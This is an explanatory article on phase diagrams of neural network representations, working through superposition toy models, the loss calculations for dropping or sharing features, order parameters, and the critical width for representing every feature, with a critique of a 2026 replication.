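# Phase diagrams of learned representations: how data and training settings decide what a neural network represents

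## What is a phase diagram of a learned representation?

A phase diagram of a learned representation shows what neural networks encode after training under different conditions. Its axes are settings, such as how often a property appears in the data or how large the network is. Within each region, training produces one kind of internal encoding, and the lines between regions mark where that kind changes. The name comes from physical chemistry, where the phase diagram of water shows whether ice, liquid or vapour is stable at each combination of temperature and pressure.

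Physicists were studying phase transitions in neural networks in the 1980s. They studied the Hopfield network, a model of memory whose recall degrades quickly once the number of stored patterns exceeds about 0.138 times the number of neurons (Pei, 2025, *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*). They also studied the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1988 on a transition in how much a perceptron can store. Phase diagrams of internal features are more recent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) drew one for a very small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and much of the later work starts from it.

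### Features as directions

A neural network turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output, through several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable coefficients, called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for a given input are its activations. Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. People choose the data, the loss and the shape of the network, but training determines what the hidden layers encode, and finding that out takes experiment or calculation.

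A hidden layer that produces *m* numbers has width *m*, and its activations are the coordinates of a point in a space of *m* dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, for instance that a text is in French or that a picture contains a dog. Most research on the subject assumes that a network represents a feature as a direction in this space. If feature 1 has the value f₁ and the direction w₁, feature 2 the value f₂ and the direction w₂, and so on, the activations are the sum

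h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

and a later layer can read a feature back by measuring how far h lies along that feature's direction. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models stand for words, give the best-known evidence: take the embedding of "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to "queen". The assumption is still a hypothesis, and even the word "feature" is somewhat loose. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of it and hold none of them very firmly.

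If a feature's direction has length zero, the feature has no effect on the activations, so the network does not encode it. The representation is the set of features the network encodes and their arrangement, which mostly means the angles between their directions. Looking at single neurons can give a misleading picture of this arrangement. In an example from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), two features lie along two neurons at right angles. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and rotating them back recovers every value.

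### Two features on one line

A space of *m* dimensions has room for at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. A network with more than *m* features to represent must either drop some or let their directions overlap. Superposition is the second option, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, the error that one active feature adds to the readout of another.

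Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and a hidden layer of one number, h. Each feature equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network can use h to store feature 1, so that h = f₁, and always output 0 for feature 2. It is then wrong whenever feature 2 is active, so its average squared error is *p*.

Or it can point the two features in opposite directions along the line, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer takes the positive part of h as feature 1 and the positive part of −h as feature 2. When only feature 2 is active, h = −1, so a linear readout of feature 1 would give −1 instead of 0. The ReLU removes this interference by turning the −1 into 0. It cannot help when both features are active, because they cancel to give h = 0 and both outputs are off by 1. Both features are active with probability *p*², so the average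 error is 2*p*².

When features are rare, sharing gives a much lower error than dropping. At *p* = 0.1, dropping a feature gives an error of 0.1 and sharing gives 0.02. At *p* = 0.8, the errors are 0.8 and 1.28, so dropping is better. The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/2, so this is a phase diagram with one axis and one boundary. At the boundary, the length of feature 2's direction jumps from 1 to 0. The lowest achievable error is 2*p*² up to the boundary and *p* after it, so it stays continuous while its slope changes from 2 to 1.

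The position of the boundary depends on what the readout can output. If the network can output the average value *p* for a dropped feature instead of 0, the loss from dropping it is only *p*(1 − *p*). If the shared readout is unchanged, the boundary then moves to *p* = 1/3. A phase diagram therefore describes a particular network and loss.

### The settings on the axes

A control parameter is a setting that a researcher varies. These are the ones that appear most often on the axes:

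| Control parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Activation probability (*p*) | The chance that a feature is non-zero on a given input; sparsity is 1 − *p* |
| Importance | The weight that the loss gives to errors on a feature |
| Width (*m*) | The number of dimensions in the hidden layer |
| Weight decay | The strength of a pull towards zero on the weights during training |
| Learning rate | The size of each training step |
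| Amount of data | The number of training examples, or the sample complexity (α): that number divided by the relevant dimension of the problem |
| Mixing ratio (*r*) | The share of the training data that comes from one source |

Activation probability and importance are easy to set in artificial data and hard to set in real text, so experiments that vary them mostly use artificial data. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favors a solution with small weights over one with large weights that fits the data equally well. Sample complexity, α, is the number of examples divided by the dimension of the problem, because the number of examples needed depends on the dimension. Ten thousand examples are plenty for a problem of dimension 100 (α = 100) but very few for one of dimension one million (α = 0.01).

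A researcher can draw a phase diagram by experiment by picking two settings, laying a grid over their values and training networks from scratch at every grid point, preferably several from different random starting weights. A grid of 20 by 20 points with five networks at each takes 2,000 training runs, so small networks are more practical. A theorist instead calculates which arrangement has the lowest loss, or the highest probability, at each point.

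### Order parameters and kinds of transition

An order parameter is a measured number that distinguishes one phase from another. Density, for example, distinguishes liquid water from vapour. For a network, the order parameter may be the fraction of features represented, as in *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026). It may also be a measure of specialisation, which occurs when hidden units that start out interchangeable align with different features.

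In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps at the boundary. When water boils at sea-level pressure, for example, its density drops by more than 99.9 per cent at 100 °C. In a continuous transition, the order parameter has a kink at the boundary but no jump. The magnetisation of a piece of iron, for example, shrinks smoothly as the iron is heated, reaches zero at about 770 °C and stays there. A rapid change with neither a jump nor a kink is a crossover, which physicists do not count as a phase transition. The boundary between liquid water and vapour ends at a critical point, at 374 °C and high pressure, so heating and compressing water along a path around that point can turn liquid into vapour smoothly, without crossing the boundary.

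The difference between jump and kink comes from the shape of a cost curve, and Lavie and colleagues give a primer on it for neural networks. Let *q* be the order parameter and s(*q*) the cost of each value, so that the system settles where s is lowest. A standard example of a continuous transition is

s(*q*) = (a/2)*q*² + (b/4)*q*⁴, with b > 0.

While *a* is positive, the lowest point is at *q* = 0. When a change in a setting makes *a* negative, the lowest point splits into two, which move out from zero to *q* = ±√(−a/b). Just before this happens, the curve flattens around *q* = 0 and *q* fluctuates more, so a continuous transition gives some warning in principle. A first-order transition needs a curve with two separate dips. As the setting changes, one dip becomes deeper than the other and the best value of *q* jumps to it, although the old dip is still there. The curve need not flatten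 beforehand. In the two-feature example, sharing and dropping are two such dips, equally deep at *p* = 1/2.

Strictly, these transitions are sharp only in the large-size limit, because a system with some randomness does not always sit at the lowest point. In the cases that Lavie and colleagues treat, the probability of a value *q* is proportional to exp(−Λs(*q*)), where Λ grows with the size of the system. If two equally wide dips differ in depth by 0.01, a system with Λ = 10 is in the deeper one about 52 per cent of the time. With Λ = 10,000, the odds in favour of the deeper one are e¹⁰⁰ to one. The average order parameter of a small system therefore slides from one value to the other over a range of settings, and the range narrows as the system grows. A glass of water holds nearly 10²⁵ molecules, so its transitions look sharp.

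Networks are much smaller than that. For them, the large-size limit usually means infinitely many dimensions and examples at fixed ratios, though the details vary. Guo and colleagues, for example, need a large width and many active features per input, with a total number of features far larger than either. The two-feature example has a perfect jump with only one dimension because it assumes that the network finds the exact minimum of the average loss, which leaves no randomness to blur the jump. Real training doesn't meet this assumption, because it has random starting weights, limited data and a finite number of steps. Elhage and colleagues say openly that they use "phase change" more loosely, to mean any discontinuous change, whether or not it involves a large-size limit. Whether a particular boundary sharpens with size has to be tested separately.

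### Where the comparison with water stops

Ice has many crystal forms, each a separate phase. Elhage and colleagues compare these forms to the many ways features can share dimensions, and in that sense "superposition" is a family of phases.

No single quantity works as an order parameter for neural networks in general, though researchers have found good ones for particular small models. Pei matches the concepts of physics to those of neural networks one by one, with the loss in place of energy and the weights in place of the interactions between magnetic atoms, and finds no counterpart for the order parameter, which is too strong a conclusion for those small models. Without a general order parameter, each study picks its own, and a change can look abrupt in one measure and gradual in another. Physicists guard against this by checking several independent quantities at once, and *Evidence of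 Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies the same check to a network.

The phase diagram of water also shows only equilibrium states, so it omits water that stays liquid for a while below its freezing point. A network may stay permanently in an arrangement that is worse than the best one available, because training stopped or got stuck there. A map from experiments can therefore disagree with a map from calculation even when both are correct. One can carry the same glass of water across a boundary and back, but neighbouring points on a network's phase diagram are usually different networks, each trained from scratch.

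### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Machine-learning researchers use "phase transition" for three kinds of change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a useful rule for telling them apart, which is to state the sequence of models and the measured quantity before calling anything emergent.

A transition can be **a change between separately trained networks**, seen across a series of fully trained networks that differ in one setting, for example a hundred networks with a hundred values of *p*. The setting can also be the amount of data. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call a transition "Bayesian" when the number of examples varies and the theory follows the probability distribution over all possible weights given the data, instead of the path of one training run.

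**Some transitions happen during one training run**, while the settings stay fixed. Chen and colleagues call these transitions "dynamical". Researchers study them through checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. One well-known case is grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training set. Another is the formation of induction heads in language models. These models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and their attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Induction heads can form within a short stretch of training, and they contribute to in-context learning, which is the use of examples or patterns in the prompt without any change to the weights.

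**A change in capability as models grow.** A skill that small models lack appears in larger ones. This meaning has the most obvious practical importance, because a frontier training run, which trains one of the most capable models of its time, often goes beyond the sizes anyone has tested. It is also the meaning most prone to measurement artefacts. Suppose a test requires ten correct tokens in a row and a model gets each token right independently. If its accuracy per token rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its score on the test rises from 11 to 60 per cent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, such effects explain some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in smooth measures and in internal representations.

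Phase diagrams record changes between separately trained networks, the main subject of what follows. How these changes relate to those during training and those with scale has to be shown. During a single run, the width and data mix usually stay fixed while the weights change, and the weights need not pass through the arrangements that networks with other settings end up in. When developers scale up a model, they tend to change width, data and learning rate together, so the larger model differs on several axes at once. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes the effect of scale on internal structure as less explored than the effects of training time and data composition.

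## When does a small network drop a feature, and when does it let features share a dimension?

The example with two on/off features compared arrangements picked by hand. Elhage and colleagues instead trained networks to see which arrangements they learn. Their toy model compresses *n* features into a hidden layer of *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and is trained to reconstruct all *n* features from that layer.

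### The model and its loss

The input x is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the features are independent of one another. The network computes

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is an *m* × *n* weight matrix whose column *i*, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature *i* in the hidden layer. The network uses the transpose, Wᵀ, to recover the features along the same directions, so the interference between two features depends on the inner product Wᵢ·Wⱼ. This product is zero when the directions are at right angles and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. The bias b adds a constant to each output, which lets the network output the average value of a feature it has dropped. A negative bias can also remove small amounts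 of interference.

Training minimises the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

Elhage and colleagues found that a layer of width 2, given five features of unequal importance, represents more of them as sparsity increases. When the features are dense, the layer represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity (*p* = 0.2), it represents four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions, and drops only the least important one. At 90 per cent sparsity, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon. In a network with 20 features and width 5, where each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before, the less important features start sharing dimensions first as sparsity increases, and the most important ones do so last.

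### Feature benefit and interference

Without the ReLU, sharing never pays. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss of the linear network is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1, a gain that Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit. The second sum is the interference. Placing two equally important features in opposite directions on one line reduces the first sum to 0 but raises the second to 2, whereas dropping one of them gives a lower total of 1. However sparse the features are, the best linear network keeps only as many directions as it has dimensions, as in principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most.

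The ReLU changes the second sum. One can sort the inputs by how many features are active and write the loss as

L = (1−*p*)ⁿL₀ + *p*(1−*p*)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + *p*ⁿLₙ,

where Lₖ adds up the average losses over all choices of *k* active features. L₀ only penalises positive biases. L₁ contains the benefit and interference terms for inputs with a single active feature, and for rare features it outweighs everything after it. On such inputs the ReLU removes negative interference, as in the on/off example. What remains is the error from inputs with two or more active features, and this error shrinks much faster than *p* as features become rarer.

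### Two features, one dimension

To draw a phase diagram, Elhage and colleagues used the smallest case, with *n* = 2 and *m* = 1. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1, varied the importance of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

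Two numbers show what happens to feature 2. The length ‖W₂‖ is near 0 if the network drops the feature and near 1 if the network represents it. The overlap, which is the squared projection of the other feature onto the direction of feature 2, is 0 if feature 2 has the dimension to itself and about 1 if the two features share it. When features are dense, the network drops feature 2 if it is less important than the other feature and uses the whole dimension for it if it is more important. When features are sparse, the two share the dimension as an antipodal pair over a wide range of importances. The boundaries between these regions are fairly sharp. Researchers at Redwood Research and DeepMind independently reproduced the diagrams.

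The boundary follows from a short calculation. Suppose first that feature 2 is at most as important as feature 1, so I ≤ 1.

**Dropping feature 2.** The network reproduces feature 1 perfectly and outputs the average of feature 2, *p*/2. The remaining error is the variance of feature 2. A uniform value on [0,1] has an average square of 1/3, so the variance is *p*/3 − (*p*/2)², and the loss is

I(*p*/3 − *p*²/4).

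**Sharing.** With W = (1, −1) and zero bias, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are the positive parts of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. If at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, the larger feature comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller feature comes out as 0. Both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is ∫₀¹ t²·2(1−t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and both features are active with probability *p*², so the loss is

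*p*²(1 + I)/6.

Setting the two losses equal and dividing by *p* gives I/3 = *p*(2 + 5I)/12, and so

*p* = 4I/(2 + 5I).

When the two features are equally important (I = 1), the boundary is at *p* = 4/7, or about 0.57. At I = 0.1 it is at 0.4/2.5 = 0.16, so a feature with a tenth of the other's importance shares the dimension only if it is active on fewer than about one input in six. When I is above 1, the alternative to sharing is to drop feature 1, and the same steps give a boundary of *p* = 4/(5 + 2I), which is again 0.16 at I = 10. The regions for dropping feature 2, dropping feature 1 and sharing all meet at I = 1 and *p* = 4/7.

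At that point both formulas give a loss of 16/147, about 0.11, but the sharing loss rises with *p* at a rate of 8/21 and the dropping loss at a rate of 1/21. The lowest achievable loss therefore has a kink where the curves cross. For I just below 1, ‖W₂‖ jumps from 1 to 0 at the crossing, which makes the transition first-order.

### How far the calculation can be trusted

Shi and colleagues point out that such calculations compare only selected candidates. Slightly different arrangements may have lower loss. For example, the antipodal pair errs only by giving outputs that are too small, so a slightly positive bias lowers its loss a little. The losses of the two named arrangements cross at exactly 4/7, which approximates the boundary for the trained network.

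In a commentary published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the full loss for two features and one dimension without a bias, for every possible W. He found an arrangement missing from the original list, in which both features point in the same direction with length about 1/√2. Both outputs are then the average of the two features, so the network confuses them. When the features are equally important, the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as for dropping a feature in a network with a bias. McGrath also found that the best weights change smoothly in one part of the diagram, which explains a blurred area where the three regions meet. The change from the antipodal pair to the confused arrangement appears to be a jump. So "first-order" correctly describes the crossing of fixed candidates, but only part of the real boundary.

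*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a proof for very rare features that doesn't depend on a list of candidates. It replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and assumes equally important features with values symmetric around zero. Without overlap, the best arrangement lowers the loss by an amount proportional to *pm*. With the cube, more than *m*³ features, and *p* below about 1/*m*³, overlapping directions lower it by an amount proportional to *pm*³. The proof doesn't determine the constants, so it gives no boundary of the kind worked out above, but it shows that sharing lowers the loss more than avoiding overlap does, and that its advantage increases as the layer grows.

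### Three features, two dimensions

For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues again varied the importance of the third feature and compared the trained networks with four possible solutions. The network can drop the third feature or drop one of the other two. It can also keep all three by giving one feature its own dimension and making the other two share. The feature with its own dimension can be the third or one of the first two.

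The losses from the two-feature case still apply. When the third feature is the least important, it belongs in the pair that shares a dimension, because an error on it adds little to the loss. It drops out above the same boundary as before, *p* = 4I/(2 + 5I). When the third feature is the most important, it has its own dimension at every *p*. The other two features then share a dimension below *p* = 4/7, and one of them drops out above it, regardless of I. At low *p*, the third feature therefore moves from a shared dimension to its own once its importance passes 1. With only one dimension available, that move requires a higher importance.

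The candidates leave out a symmetric arrangement with three directions 120 degrees apart. Shi and colleagues show that it recovers any single active feature exactly, but that three equally active features cancel to h = 0, the same hidden state as an empty input. At equal importance and with zero bias, its loss is 3*p*²/8 + *p*³/8. A pair plus a dedicated dimension has a loss of *p*²/3, which is lower at every *p*, so including the symmetric arrangement would not change which candidate has the lowest loss in that case.

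### Fractions of a dimension

With many features, it helps to ask how much of a dimension each one gets. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature *i* as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has Dᵢ = 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. In an antipodal pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three directions at 120 degrees, the inner products are −1/2, so each feature has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

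Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. One might expect the average share of a dimension to fall smoothly as features become rarer. Instead it stays at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, where antipodal pairs dominate. The values for single features cluster at a few fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each |
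|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, the problem of how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. The resemblance arises because, when all represented features have length 1 and the bias is zero, minimising the loss on inputs with one active feature amounts to spreading points over a sphere. Five charges on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, which consists of a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Its features therefore appear at dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, and the networks have no cluster at 3/5, the average for five features in three dimensions. Splitting the layer into perpendicular blocks like these prevents interference between blocks.

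Elhage and colleagues find the geometry almost too elegant and think some of it is probably peculiar to this model. Two of them later noticed that the shapes are cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts longer. Individual features also jump between these fractions during training. In versions of the model with thousands of features, Guo and colleagues find phases of partial and full representation.

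### Unequal and correlated features

Real features differ in frequency and importance. Elhage and colleagues took five equal features in two dimensions with *p* = 0.05, which form a regular pentagon, and varied how often one of them is active. When it is active more often, the other four directions move away from it, and when it is active less often, they move closer. Below a certain frequency, the network drops the rare feature and arranges the other four as two antipodal pairs. Training in two dimensions often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so they trained each case several times. From the stuck runs, they could measure the loss of each arrangement even where the other was better. The two loss curves continue past the point where they cross, which is direct evidence of a first-order transition.

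Correlation has a stronger effect, because the loss from an antipodal pair depends on how often its two features are active together. If they never are, sharing a dimension adds no loss, and networks do tend to place mutually exclusive features opposite each other. If two equally important features are always active on the same inputs, with independent values, an antipodal pair adds *p*/3 to the loss, which is more than dropping one of them adds at every *p*. Storing their average adds only *p*/12. Elhage and colleagues observed this kind of merging with three correlated pairs in two dimensions. When the features are sparse, the six directions form a hexagon with correlated features side by side. As the features become denser, each pair gradually collapses into a single direction, giving the PCA solution. With enough dimensions, the network places correlated features at right angles instead.

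Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can be helpful. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, a positive overlap between their directions lets each word help reconstruct the other. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations run in a circle, they varied only the network's width. Below width 6, the feature directions form a circle, as PCA would arrange them. From width 6 to 10 they form antipodal pairs, and at width 12 each feature has its own dimension.

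They then trained the same kind of network on real text, using the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia corpus (after removing very common function words) as features. At width 200, the word directions form clusters by meaning. At width 800 the clusters are weaker, but weight decay restores them. Weight decay favors the PCA-like arrangement because its squared weights add up to only *m*. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for every represented feature, so the total is roughly the number of features. Clusters and circles resemble what researchers see in language models more closely than pentagons do, so the toy model's polygons probably depend on features being independent as well as sparse.

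### A criterion based on the fourth moment

Sparsity matters in these examples because it makes a feature's values more extreme, mostly zero but occasionally large. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this into an exact criterion for a related model. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it receives, which Shi and colleagues confirm is the same quantity as Dᵢ. The capacities of all features can add up to at most *m*, the number of dimensions.

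When the loss is at its minimum, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot lower it. A small increment of capacity must therefore lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even its first increment would lower the loss by less than this amount, and it gets a full dimension if even its last increment lowers the loss by more. Features share dimensions only when capacity has diminishing returns. If each increment lowers the loss by more than the one before, every feature gets either no capacity or a full dimension.

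Their model computes a single number, y = Σᵢvᵢxᵢ², in which vᵢ acts as the importance of feature *i*. The network squares its hidden activations and adds them up, with a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error at the best bias is

(k − 1) Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Here k is the average of xᵢ⁴, which is the kurtosis for features scaled in this way. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions with rare, large values.

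The formula again sets feature benefit against interference, and it shows why the threshold is k = 3. There, both sums have weight 2, and the problem reduces to an ordinary linear approximation, whose best solution keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest. Above 3, neglecting a feature is penalized more heavily relative to interference, so features of intermediate importance share dimensions. At 3 or below, each feature gets either its own dimension or none. For a feature that is active with probability *p* and then uniform on an interval around zero, k = 9/(5*p*), so sharing requires *p* < 0.6. This is close to the 4/7 found above, but the two networks have different tasks, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

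With six features in three dimensions, five of them of importance 1, and *p* = 0.1 (so k = 18), the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues give the sixth feature no capacity if its importance is below 0.18, a fraction of a dimension between 0.18 and about 2.1, and a full dimension above that. Its capacity rises continuously through the middle range. When *p* is 0.6 or more, its capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as its importance passes 1. The phase diagram therefore has a first-order line that ends at a critical point, like the line between liquid water and vapour, and opens into a region with continuous boundaries. Scherlis and colleagues note the resemblance but doubt that the finer laws of critical points have any counterpart here.

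Trained versions of this model with squared, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed ReLU) activations all have a diagram of this general shape. The reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues differs in the sharing region, where capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large area because features come in pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in that model may still share a dimension when it is orders of magnitude more important than the rest. One reason, from the earlier calculation, is that three antipodal pairs fill the layer, so giving one feature its own dimension may force another out. If it does, the exchange lowers the loss only when the feature's importance is above 2/*p* − 5/2, which is almost 200 at *p* = 0.01. Whether a feature enters the representation gradually or with a jump therefore depends on the task and the activation function as well as on the data.

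### A replication in 2026

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment in July 2026 with equally important features and a fixed width of 20. Bal used 1, 2, 4 and 8 features per dimension, seven levels of sparsity and three networks at each point. The table gives the fraction of features that Bal classes as having a dimension of their own:

| Sparsity (1 − *p*) | 2 features per dimension | 4 features per dimension | 8 features per dimension |
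|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 and above | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row's label is misleading, since 40 features cannot each have their own dimension in a layer of width 20. The error comes from Bal's formula, which divides ‖Wᵢ‖² by Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² without scaling Wᵢ to length 1 in the denominator. With dense features the network learns the PCA solution, for which these two quantities are equal, so every feature scores 1 however much it overlaps with others. It is safer to read the table as showing where the network stops behaving like a linear one.

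Read this way, the table can be used to test the boundary calculated above. With at least two equally important features per dimension, the choice between the PCA solution and antipodal pairs depends on the same comparison in every dimension, so the calculation predicts a change at *p* = 4/7, or sparsity 0.43, for all three columns. The measured change occurs below sparsity 0.3 with two features per dimension and near 0.6 with four or eight. The prediction is roughly right, but it doesn't capture how the change shifts with the number of features per dimension.

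Bal also reports a possible new regime of "diffuse sharing" with 160 features at 99 per cent sparsity. Every feature scores only about 0.08, low enough to suggest that the network has dropped it, but the squared lengths average 1.40. The original definition multiplies the score by the squared length, which gives about 0.11, close to the highest possible average of 0.125 for 160 features in 20 dimensions. The network is therefore using nearly all of its capacity, and each feature overlaps slightly with many others, as expected with eight features per dimension.

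The control with 20 features in 20 dimensions shows how stopping training too early can distort such a diagram. Each feature can have its own dimension, so perfect reconstruction is possible at every sparsity. After 1,500 training steps, however, about 8 per cent of the features appeared to be in superposition at 95 per cent sparsity, and 82 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity. After 8,000 steps none did, and the loss was close to zero. A feature that is active on one input in a hundred contributes little to each training update, so its direction takes longer to settle, and a half-trained network can look as if it had packed features together. Bal could spot the error because the right answer was known in advance. It usually isn't known when there are more features than dimensions, and a fixed number of training steps can then create a false boundary at exactly the sparsities where theory predicts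 a real one.

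## How wide must a network be before it represents every feature?

Most of the layers discussed so far had at most thirty dimensions, few enough for their features to settle into recognisable pairs, triangles and pentagons. With thousands of features, nobody can list the possible arrangements, so Guo and colleagues treat the feature directions statistically. They trained the same toy model with *n* = 10,000 equally important features and varied its width. Each feature is active with the same probability *p*, so an input has Ē = *np* active features on average, and each active feature takes a random value between 0 and 2. They used no weight decay, and they drew new inputs at every step, so limited data could not affect the results.

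### Partial and full representation

With Ē = 50, a narrow layer represents only some of the features. The lengths ‖Wᵢ‖ fall into two groups, one near 0 and one around 1, with almost equal lengths within each group. The features are identical in the data, so which ones the network drops must be random. In a wide layer, the lengths form a single group, and all of them are appreciably above 0.

To count the represented features without choosing a cut-off, Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio

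*r* = (Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖⁴.

Here *r* is a number of features, not the mixing ratio. If *k* directions have the same length and the rest have length zero, *r* is exactly *k*. Very short directions add little to *r*. For example, three directions of length 1 and one of length 0.1 give *r* = 3.02.

The order parameter is *r*/*n*, the fraction of features represented. It rises with width, reaches 1 at a critical width *m*\* and stays there. The transition is continuous because *r*/*n* reaches 1 without a jump. The narrow layers are in superposition too, because *r* exceeds *m* at every width in the experiment. The number of features per dimension is highest near the transition.

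Fluctuations should grow near a continuous transition. Guo and colleagues looked for this growth by repeating some settings with ten random seeds. The spread of *r*/*n* increased only mildly below the transition, and the relative spread of the loss had no peak near it.

### What it costs to represent a feature

To explain the boundary, Guo and colleagues assume that *r* features have directions of equal length and the other *n* − *r* have none. The average squared error per feature is then

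L = (*r*/*n*)L_rep + (1 − *r*/*n*)L_drop.

When the network drops a feature, the error is that feature's variance, as in the two-feature case. For values between 0 and 2 the average square is 4/3, so L_drop = 4*p*/3 − *p*². For rare features this is close to 4*p*/3, whatever the width.

The other active features add noise to a represented feature. Each contributes its value times the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of the represented feature. When many features are active, the sum of these contributions is roughly Gaussian noise. Its variance is the number of active represented features, times 4/3, times the average squared cosine.

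That last factor has a minimum, the Welch bound. Put the inner products of *r* unit vectors in a square table. The diagonal entries sum to *r*, and in *m* dimensions the table has at most *m* non-zero eigenvalues, so the squares of all its entries sum to at least *r*²/*m*. Subtracting the *r* diagonal ones and dividing by the *r*(*r* − 1) remaining entries gives

average squared cosine ≥ (*r* − *m*)/(*m*(*r* − 1)).

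For five directions in two dimensions, this minimum is 3/8, and a regular pentagon reaches it. When *r* is much larger than *m*, the bound is close to 1/*m*, the value for directions chosen at random. Guo and colleagues assume that training reaches the bound. The trained directions do reach it in a variant of the model that forces all lengths to be equal.

On most inputs a given feature is inactive and its output should be 0. A negative bias makes the ReLU output 0 for noise below a threshold of β standard deviations. The chance that Gaussian noise exceeds this threshold falls roughly as exp(−β²/2), while inactive features outnumber active ones by about 1/*p* to one. For very rare features the best choice is therefore β² ≈ 2 ln(1/*p*), which produces the logarithm in the final result.

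The bias also lowers the output of active features by β standard deviations of the noise. Making the directions slightly longer than 1 removes three quarters of the resulting squared error. The remaining quarter dominates the loss of a represented feature:

L_rep ≈ *p* · ¼ · 2 ln(1/*p*) · (4/3)(*pr*/*m*) = (2/3)*p*²(*r*/*m*) ln(1/*p*).

### The critical width

Only *r* is left to choose. With *x* = *r*/*n* for the fraction represented, the total loss becomes

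L = (4*p*/3) · [1 − *x* + *x*² · Ē ln(*n*/Ē)/(2*m*)].

The −*x* term is the feature benefit and the *x*² term is the interference. The loss is lowest at *x* = *m*/(Ē ln(*n*/Ē)), or at *x* = 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. The network therefore represents everything once the width reaches

*m*\* = Ē ln(*n*/Ē).

For *n* = 10,000 and Ē = 50, this is 50 × ln 200, or about 265. The general formula has a constant factor in front, 4σ²/(v̄² + σ²), where v̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of an active feature's value. This factor equals 1 for values spread evenly between 0 and 2.

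| Active features per input (Ē) | *m*\* for 10,000 features | *m*\* for 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 115 |
| 50 | 265 | 495 |
| 100 | 461 | 921 |

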